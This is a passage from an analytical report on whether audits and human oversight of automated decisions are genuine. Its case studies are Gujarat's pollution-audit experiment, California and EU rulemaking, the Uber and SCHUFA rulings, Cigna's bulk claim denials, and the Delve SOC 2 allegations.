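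The bank can also make its officers look better through its choice of errors. If they performed like Beck and colleagues' workers, they would catch 41 of 50 errors if all were confused digits, but only 15 or 16 if all required an understanding of the rules, and the bank could honestly publish either result. Frequency matters too, since an officer who meets an error every 20 cases may stay more alert than one who meets an error every 500.

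Planted errors also reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. A model that refuses slightly too many women might never produce a file that looks wrong, so the bank would still need someone to compare outcomes across groups.

A company that designs its own test, picks the errors and reports the score has a reason to make the test easy. An outside auditor could do all three instead, but the company normally chooses and pays the auditor.

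### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The best experiment on whether payment changes an inspector's report concerns factory pollution. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

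But the plants still chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half for a package of four changes:

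- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

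Under the old system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. They showed only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulate air pollution, while back-checks found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants at 75 to 100% of the limit, while back-checks found 19% in that range. Reporting that a plant narrowly complied presumably seemed less suspicious than reporting that it was very clean.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than it was found in back-checks. With the four changes, the gap fell to about 5 points, an 81% reduction in false reports of compliance. Some auditors still altered their figures slightly. In the reformed group, 39% of particulate reports were just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

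In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, auditors reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four researchers' own network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. It came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

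The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters improved. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the actions it took were closure notices or orders to cut off utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, those measures made up under 10% of actions. More accurate reports therefore made little difference to a plant that was slightly over the limit.

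Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but in the second year no plants received the other three changes without it. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, and warn that the results could fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

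Gujarat later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, reports that the regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and expert rechecking in January 2015. National rules issued a decade later also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

### Auditors of AI on Gujarat's terms

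The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in New York, where employers choose and pay the people who audit their hiring software. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in every such market have poor incentives to tell the truth, but caution that their results may not apply in other sectors. There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI auditors.

Independent payment would do little to improve an audit whose requirements are too weak. Gujarat's auditors reported pollution readings, which they could falsify. An auditor of human oversight who only has to confirm that an override button exists can truthfully write "yes", whoever pays her. Independent payment would become useful once the audit included a measure that a bank would have a reason to exaggerate, such as the share of AI errors its reviewers catch.

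Back-checks would also be harder than for pollution, where the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. A second auditor could give Anna another 50 planted errors, but she might catch 36 one month and 43 the next by chance, and she might be more careful after the first test. So a regulator would need to see a consistent gap across many reviewers before accusing the first auditor of cheating.

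Random assignment could be expensive too. A pollution auditor can measure a new plant's wastewater in a day, but an AI auditor may need weeks to understand a scoring model and get data from its supplier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields might keep the same client for more than a year. The fee would have to cover the testing, because an auditor who cannot afford to prepare 250 convincing false applications will use the checklist instead.

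Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a credit-scoring system assesses its own system, so there is no compulsory outside auditor for a regulator to assign. A regulator could still use back-checks by testing a random sample of banks itself.

Accurate reports would then need to have consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A bank that receives an accurate report of a 10% catch rate has much less to fear, at least until authorities can enforce Article 14 in December 2027.

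## Public records of who writes the rules and standards

Before authorities can enforce Article 14, somebody has to define effective oversight in enough detail to check for it. Agencies and standards committees do much of that work, and the companies that will have to comply can propose wording. In the discrimination cases Edelman studied, companies' practices entered the law when judges deferred to them. If her theory holds for AI oversight, companies' practices could enter the law earlier, while officials are still writing the definition. California has published its drafts, summaries of the comments and its replies, which allow a partial test of this idea.

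### California's move from "facilitate" to "replace"

An early draft of California's rule, which the privacy vendor Syrenis reproduces on its blog, covered software even if it did no more than "facilitate human decisionmaking". The draft released for formal comment in November 2024 covered software only if it would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. In May 2025 the agency changed this to "substantially replace". *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs* (Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi, 2025) shows the last two versions side by side.

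| Version | Software covered | A loan officer who reads the file but leans heavily on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | Makes or executes a decision, or facilitates a human one | Covered |
| November 2024 | Executes a decision, or replaces or substantially facilitates a human one | Probably covered |
| May 2025 and final | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Not covered, if the officer passes the three-part test for reviewers |

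The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* attributes the change to public comments that recommended bringing the definition closer to other jurisdictions' rules. The agency wanted to focus on a riskier use of the technology, "a use without any human involvement", and to make the rules easier for businesses to implement. The agency says it may revisit the definition.

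The agency also dropped some proposed documentation requirements about oversight. The earlier text would have required a company's risk assessment to identify certain policies, procedures and training for automated decisions. The agency changed these to measures a business "may consider", and deleted a passage about evaluating the need for human involvement.

The narrower text then went out for a second round of comments, which closed on 2 June 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises the comments and gives the agency's answers. In twelve numbered comments, which may not come from twelve organisations, commenters called the human-involvement requirement too vague. They wanted reviewers to consider "necessary" information instead of "relevant" information. They also suggested requiring that reviewers be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, but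 not that they review each result. Under their proposal, a company with a protocol for what information a decision needs would have met the requirement.

The agency refused. If it had agreed, a bank could have met the test with a trained officer and a written procedure, even if the officer never opened most of the files. The agency did make one concession, explaining that a reviewer clearly does not have to analyse "all" information. A bank could use that sentence to defend a fairly short review.

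Other commenters wanted a stricter test. In three numbered comments, they asked the agency to require that the human have "sufficient authority, resources, and time" and a thorough description of the system's logic from its developer. Otherwise, they argued, automation bias would make the human's presence worth little. In seven more, commenters warned that companies would avoid the rule by adding minimal human involvement, as they said employers had done with New York City's hiring law.

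The agency rejected these changes too, but its answer is stricter than the regulation's wording. It said the duty to analyse the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". It called the definition a "performance-based standard" and denied that companies could "self-certify out of coverage". If the agency enforces the rule this way, a log of one-minute approvals could become evidence against a bank. But the statement about time is in a reply to a comment, so a company that reads only the regulation would not find it. Companies also still make the first judgement about whether the rule covers them, as employers do in New York.

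The comments greatly narrowed the rule. It no longer covers software that strongly influences a human decision. It still includes a test of what the reviewer does in each case, which is harder to satisfy with a policy document than some businesses wanted.

### AI users and compliance vendors

The appendix numbers the comments but doesn't name the commenters, so readers can't tell how many comments came from compliance vendors. Judging by their content, most of the requests seem to come from companies that use or sell AI. Commenters raised concerns about businesses with few staff, hiring platforms, inventory systems and recruiters who search applications by keyword. One said it agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce.

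These companies had an obvious reason to want a narrower rule. A compliance vendor's interests are less clear because it may sell products that are useful under either definition. The broader definition would have covered more companies, which would have needed the notices, opt-out forms and risk assessments that vendors sell. Under the narrower definition, companies benefit from proving that a human was involved, which helps vendors that sell approval workflows.

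The lobbying over New York's hiring law raises the same problem, because an AI vendor that wants fewer audits is on the opposite side from a firm that sells them. "Industry" is therefore too broad a category for testing whether compliance products shaped the law.

### How a European standard gets legal force

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explains how one comes about:

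1. The Commission sends a request to recognised standards organisations. For high-risk AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations.
2. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, write a draft.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, and members later hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

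From that point, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A supplier can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its system meets those requirements. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after publication.

If the supplier of a bank's scoring model builds an override function exactly as a published standard describes, an authority would start by presuming that the supplier had met that part of Article 14. The bank would get no similar presumption about its loan officers. According to the Commission's reply, its request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

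The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards narrows their scope further. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's "competence or resources". A standard can therefore require a supplier to provide an override, but it can hardly specify how many officers a bank must employ or how many files each may handle. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes a similar asymmetry in how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Product-safety standards have long been limited to the product, so no vendor had to lobby for this restriction.

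The checklist also asks for tests that are reproducible and objectively verifiable. This favours checking that a button exists, since Langer and colleagues think quality thresholds work for things like accuracy but are hard to apply to human oversight. But outcome tests could also meet the requirement. For example, before sale, a supplier could give typical users a fixed set of cases with planted errors and report how many errors they caught.

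### The drafts on human oversight

Europe's standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. An earlier version, listed in *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* from Serbia's standards body (ISS), covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one part. By March 2026 the committee was planning a third part for transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The version that Germany's standards body published on 7 August covers only human oversight.

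DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the German comment period and lists a price from €105.20. BSI, Britain's standards body, invited comments online, and its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* showed four in August. After the comment period, the draft still has to pass the formal vote and the Commission's assessment before it can support a presumption of conformity.

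The table of contents that DIN publishes is fuller in several places than the vendors' control lists. It has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. It also has headings for overload, how quickly a person must be able to react, and "Testing for automation bias". Deeploy's oversight controls covered neither the safe state nor automation bias.

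Headings show what a standard covers but not how much it requires. The clause on automation bias, including awareness and testing, fits on one page, while the requirements for remote biometric identification run over three. "Testing" could mean an experiment with planted errors or a few questions to users about the screen. The draft also sets out three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. If a supplier of credit-scoring software could choose retrospective review, officers might check refusals only after the letters had gone out. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, by comparison, a reviewer should act while the outcome can still change.

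Companies were selling help with the standard before this draft came out. VDE, a German technical organisation that offers AI services, said in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (February 2026) that EN 18229-1 would turn Article 14 into "engineering and governance measures". Human oversight has since moved to a different part of the standard.

A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, offers "guidance for human oversight of AI systems". Work on it began in August 2023, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a draft with a comment period that ended on 16 February 2026. DIN's *Information technology* project page still listed it as a draft in May. Even when finished, it would be less useful than the European standard for proving compliance, because it is guidance and a European standard needs firm requirements to support a presumption of conformity. Companies could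 still copy its recommendations into their policies, and vendors could cite it by number next to an entry in a control library.

### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who claimed to take part, or whom others described as taking part. It found 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

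| Affiliation | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Of the 143 people found, 55% came from companies and consultancies. The count is incomplete. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts, and not everyone lists their work on LinkedIn. If the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143 people found, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were.

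National committees also matter, because their delegations vote. In *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Kroet (2025) reports the group's figures for the share of experts representing corporate interests: 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

The Commission has given two different accounts of JTC 21's membership. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire begun that March, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The membership may have changed, or the two counts may use different categories. A self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in the questionnaire and a consultancy in the campaign group's count. The reply gives no response rate, and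 the full results are on a platform that requires a login.

Some of the companies on the committee sell compliance products. The campaign group found four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM, both of which sell governance software as well as AI. Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which advise companies on regulation, each had several people on the committee. Consultants do not have to say publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* names three experts involved in the oversight draft, gives their countries, and lists two of them as convenors, who lead a group's work.

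Membership matters partly because drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies as draft material. The closer the standard is to a company's policy, the less the company has to change. Edelman's theory predicts almost exactly this, but Shrishak was describing standard-setting in general and gave no example from human oversight.

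### The reply on expertise and openness

In its defence, the Commission argues that standards need people who know how the products work, and that companies are the main users of standards. It also argues that AI suppliers could not take part at all if JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups. This is a strong argument against excluding suppliers, but a weaker one against publishing participants' names and employers.

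The Commission also points to its own supervision. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, without drafting or voting. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. Groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses receive EU money to participate. The European Trade Union Confederation gets an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only AI. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, so large companies do not hold every influential position.

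CEN and CENELEC list their efforts at openness in an annex to the reply, including a public website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They say these go beyond what is customary for other standards. But their rules keep working documents inside the organisations. In their code of conduct, they also tell participants who use information from a meeting not to reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, without their consent.

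The European Ombudsman investigated after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

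### When the committee did not adopt industry's standard

The clearest case of companies trying to turn existing practice into a European rule involves ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for which many vendors already sell preparation and certificates. An expert on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the Act's quality-management requirement. The Microsoft employee who edited the international standard was also the European committee's editor on the subject.

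The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The standard deals with risk to the organisation, while the Act deals with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank that wrongly refuses 50 applicants might count the lost profit as a small risk to itself, but the Act would still cover the harm to the applicants. If the Commission had accepted the standard, companies that already held the certificate would have gained a great deal, and so would the firms that helped them get it.

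The committee went through the international text line by line and agreed to depart from it where European law required. The companies therefore failed to get their finished text accepted unchanged, despite their numbers and experience. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, but offered no direct evidence.

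### What would count as evidence of vendor influence

A good case that a compliance vendor shaped the definition of oversight would need a draft from before the vendor intervened, the vendor's dated submission, and a later text closer to that submission. The statute or another country's law should not already explain the change. The case would be stronger if an official credited the submission or a participant described how the wording was agreed.

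Similar wording alone is weak evidence that a commenter influenced a rule or standard. In California's second comment round, one commenter proposed that the definition include profiling "that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking", a phrase taken from the agency's own revised definition. The agency added almost exactly those words and listed the addition among its "non-substantial" changes. Likewise, European vendors and the draft standard both use "override" and "reverse" because Article 14 does.

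Attendance is little evidence of influence, as the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates. But influence can also leave no trace in the text. If a company supplies its internal policy before the committee has drafted anything, there is no earlier draft to compare with the result. A company might also persuade colleagues not to propose a caseload limit, and the record would then contain no such proposal.

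By these criteria, California's record is good evidence that commenters narrowed the rule, because the agency says so, but it does not establish that compliance vendors were among those commenters. In Britain, nobody can yet compare a vendor's submission with the regulator's adopted guidance on human involvement, because the regulator had not published the final version by mid-November 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of vendors' submissions with the European Commission's guidance on high-risk systems either. For the European standard, the best evidence would be companies' contributions before the public draft, but CEN and CENELEC treat those as internal documents.

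## Cases in which someone looked behind the paperwork

The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, but courts have already decided whether particular human reviews were real. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so in April 2023, in a dispute between Uber and drivers whose accounts the company had closed.

### Uber's fraud reviewers

Uber's software looks for patterns that suggest cheating, such as irregular trips. Based on such patterns, Uber accused several drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialist risk team investigated and made the decision.

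A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the appeal court wanted more detail. Uber had not explained the risk team's qualifications or knowledge, and nobody from the company had talked to the drivers in person. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the closures counted as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It ordered Uber to give drivers information about the logic behind them.

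The judges never watched the risk team at work, and its members may have been more careful than Uber managed to show. But the ruling depended on the burden of proof. The court expected Uber to show that the review was meaningful, and a general description of a team and a procedure was not enough. A bank would have the same difficulty if it could produce 1,000 approvals but no evidence of its loan officers' training or how they used the files.

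The two Dutch courts also resemble the two kinds of judge in Edelman's sample of discrimination cases. The first court relied on the company's description of its procedure. Two years later, on the drivers' appeal, the second court asked whether the procedure did what the law required.

### When the score is the decision

Uber both produced the signal and made the decision. In lending, one company often calculates a score and another decides what to do with it, so it is less obvious which has to comply with Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

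SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA supplied the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions.

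The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a barristers' chambers, quotes the fact that mattered most, which is that too low a score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The court's reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would have no duty under these rules to give one, and the bank usually could not because it did not know the method.

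The judgment removes a defence for suppliers. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, says the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score, and that the article is a prohibition in principle, even if nobody invokes it. A supplier in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the article's exceptions. A credit agency usually has no contract with the loan applicant and may never have asked for her consent, so it will probably have to rely on a national law that authorises the scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

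A supplier's legal position depends on what its customers do. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 99 of every 100 applicants who fall below the cut-off. At the other, loan officers read the files and lend to 40 of every 100. The supplier has done the same work for both banks, but it has probably made automated decisions only for the first. It could protect itself by finding out how each bank uses the score. It could also add a contract clause requiring "meaningful human review", which would cost far less but wouldn't show what the loan officers do.

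A high refusal rate does not prove that officers rely on the score, because careful officers might agree with an accurate one. The Court of Justice did not have to distinguish between these explanations. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), it relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A bank could test this with invented applications, showing half its officers a low score and the other half a high score for the same file. If the low score raised refusals from 30% to 90%, the officers would clearly be drawing strongly on it.

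It is also unclear how the judgment applies to some suppliers. SCHUFA calculated the scores itself from data it held. A company that only licenses a model to a bank, which then runs it on its own applicants, has a stronger argument that the bank produces the score. That argument is weaker if the supplier also hosts the software, sets the cut-off and updates the model.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Insurance rules in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, had handled these reviews for more than a decade.

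Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler than a modern AI model. Staff listed tests and treatments, along with the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for each one. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged mismatches. The flagged claims went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

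Nick van Terheyden, a patient in Maryland, received a letter with a doctor's signature stating that his blood test was not "medically necessary". Cigna's internal documents showed that its doctors had denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time nationwide. At three minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours, the work of about 47 full-time doctors over the two months.

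The doctors signed claims in bulk, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim does not mean that a doctor looked at each one for that long. Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said on the record that the PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Muney defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He said the insurer had previously paid many of them because an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, sometimes more than the bill.

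An internal presentation shows how fast sign-offs changed that calculation. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At $200 each, real reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the change would have saved. Cigna added the test. The nominal review may therefore have done harm beyond missing mistakes, because it made some denials profitable that would have lost money with a real review.

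Patients bore the cost of these denials. Van Terheyden, a doctor, owed $350 for a test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

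Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that nobody was denied care, since the reviews took place after treatment. A spokesperson also told Becker's that the system sped up payment (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). The system may well have approved many claims quickly, though the reporters could not establish how many. But fast approvals do not explain the 300,000 denials, and a patient whose claim is denied after treatment still has to pay for it.

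The number of incorrect denials is unknown. One successful appeal cannot establish an error rate, and a fixed list of tests and diagnoses might be right most of the time. There is much stronger evidence about whether anyone checked.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in Sacramento in July 2023, alleging that it had broken a California requirement to examine each insurance claim individually (Associated Press, 2023). The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds but cites the ProPublica article for it, so it does not independently confirm the number. In March 2025, the court dismissed some of the patients' legal claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

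Cigna's own managers had collected the most damaging evidence in monthly scorecards, which showed medical directors how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former official who helped conceive the system said some executives had doubted that such fast denials were legal, but that the legal department approved the system.

### What a SOC 2 report should contain

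Uber and Cigna vouched for their own reviews. Many companies that buy compliance software also want an outside opinion. The allegations against Delve, an American start-up, concern whether its customers really got one. The case is about data security, but AI governance certificates depend on a similar division of work between software vendor and auditor.

Delve sold compliance automation, often to young technology companies that needed a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. For this report, a certified public accountant assesses a company's controls over the data it handles for its customers. A Type I report covers the design of those controls at one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. SOC 2 reports are voluntary, but many large customers expect a supplier to have one.

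*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy a month before the accusations, explains that the software can gather evidence from a company's systems in one place, which saves the client from sending dozens of screenshots. But most vendors are not CPA firms, so they cannot attest that the controls work. Some refer customers to accounting firms that can, and the article warns that those firms may cut corners to meet the vendors' promises of speed.

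In March 2026, an anonymous group of customers calling itself Deepdelver published *Delve*, which sets out who should write each part of a SOC 2 report and who, the group alleges, wrote each part for Delve's customers.

| Part of the report | Who should supply it | Deepdelver's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The CPA firm | Delve wrote it in advance |
| Management's assertion that the report is accurate | The company, often from a template | The company added a signature |
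| Description of the company's systems | The company | The company added a few paragraphs and diagrams to Delve's standard text |
| List of controls | The company, often with an adviser | Delve's template supplied it |
| Tests of the controls, and their results | The CPA firm | Delve wrote them in advance |

Shared wording in the description and the list of controls could be harmless, since small software companies often use the same cloud services and need similar protections. Shared wording in the opinion and the test results is more concerning, because a customer has little reason to trust a SOC 2 report unless someone independent wrote those parts.

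### The 494 reports

Deepdelver's main evidence was a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left open to the public, with links to customers' reports. The group counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence, about software that scans devices, in 493 of them. That is good evidence of a common template, but it does not measure how similar the rest of each report was. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by a company that sells whistleblowing software, goes further and says that 493 of the reports were near-identical.

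The test results are more troubling. Of the 494 files, 259 were Type II reports. According to Deepdelver, all 259 stated that the auditor could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. The reports said that no customer had suffered a security incident, made significant changes to key personnel or lost a client of its own. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report. Under cybersecurity insurance, all 259 gave a conclusion about incidents, which has little to do with whether the company was insured.

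Some coincidence is possible, since start-ups are small and the period was only about three months. But suppose each company had just a 5% chance of a significant personnel change in that time. The chance that none of 259 independent companies had one would be

*0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017*

or about one in 590,000. Even at 1% per company, it would be only about 7%. Either these were extraordinarily stable start-ups or someone wrote the conclusion without asking them.

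Deepdelver also found files that already contained the auditor's verdict, although the customer had not yet described its business. In an email to customers sent before the article came out, which Deepdelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive called the files "draft audit reports". An auditor could in principle have tested each control and rewritten the draft before signing it. But a draft that already contains a clean result favours that result, because the auditor has to do extra work to reach any other. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would largely settle whether the auditors tested the controls themselves.

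The allegation of fabricated evidence rests more on the customers' accounts and screenshots. They say Delve offered them ready-made security exercises, risk assessments, and minutes of board meetings that never took place, which they could simply accept. A public "trust page" listed protections such as a penetration test (a simulated attack on the company's systems) before the customers had done any work.

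These customers were victims who also shared some of the blame. The writer admits adopting policies that were "technically" lies and sending a prospective client false answers drawn from them. "We kept our mouths shut," the writer says. The writer's company later lost several deals when clients asked for the documents behind the answers. Deepdelver's members therefore had reasons to blame Delve, but the confession makes their account more believable because it embarrasses them too.

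### Delve's answer

Delve denies that it issues audit reports. WeMoral quotes Delve's statement that only "independent, licensed auditors" issue final reports and opinions. SOC 2 is supposed to work this way, but the statement does not establish who wrote the text of the reports that the auditors signed.

In its published reply, Delve accused the anonymous writers of fabricating claims, picking screenshots selectively and taking data out of context. It said that policy templates are "standard across every compliance platform", and that the article ignored more than 600 automated tests. The point about templates is fair, and Drata, Vanta and Microsoft also save customers time with standard material. But ready-made minutes, if Deepdelver's account is right, record something that never happened, while a policy template tells a company what it might promise to do.

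Delve also said it was the victim of a malicious actor who had bought its product under false pretences and taken internal data. Even if true, that would not make the reports accurate. According to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network, offered free re-audits and penetration tests, and clarified that its templates were only starting points. Its chief executive said that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve has acknowledged problems with some auditors, but not fabrication.

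### What investors, courts and accountants did

Delve's investors were the first to react. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it. According to WeMoral, Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in July 2025, temporarily took its write-up of the deal offline. Neither step establishes that the allegations are true, since an investor may just want distance from bad publicity.

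In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), dated two days after the accusations, Delve customer Scape assured its own clients that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may be correct, but a SOC 2 report is meant to spare clients from having to take such an assurance on trust. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable.

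Plaintiffs in at least one lawsuit are trying to hold Delve liable as well. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software whose maker had obtained its certificates through Delve. Mercor, a recruiting company that used LiteLLM, then disclosed a data breach. According to ComplianceHub, an amended class action dated 5 April in a federal court in Texas names Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports, but this remains unproven.

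That number goes beyond Deepdelver's textual evidence, which shows shared wording in 493 files and identical test results in 259. The plaintiffs would also have to connect a bad audit to the breach. The attackers used stolen publishing credentials, and even an honest SOC 2 examination might not have stopped them. Mercor was not a Delve customer, so the people whose data leaked were two steps removed from the certificate.

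The accounting profession has concentrated on the auditors, whom it can discipline. The AICPA, the American professional body for CPAs, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards and may refer unlicensed firms to state regulators.

CPA firms undergo peer review, in which another firm inspects a selection of their engagements. In May 2026, the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers who suspect a problem should select several engagements, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across them.

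Comparing reports should catch a firm that signs the same one for everyone, since even two would reveal the copying. But this may not work for long as a test of whether auditors did anything. A language model can now write 494 differently worded reports for very little money, and reviewers would find no repeated typo in them. They would have to check whether the evidence was real, for example by calling a director to ask whether a board meeting took place.

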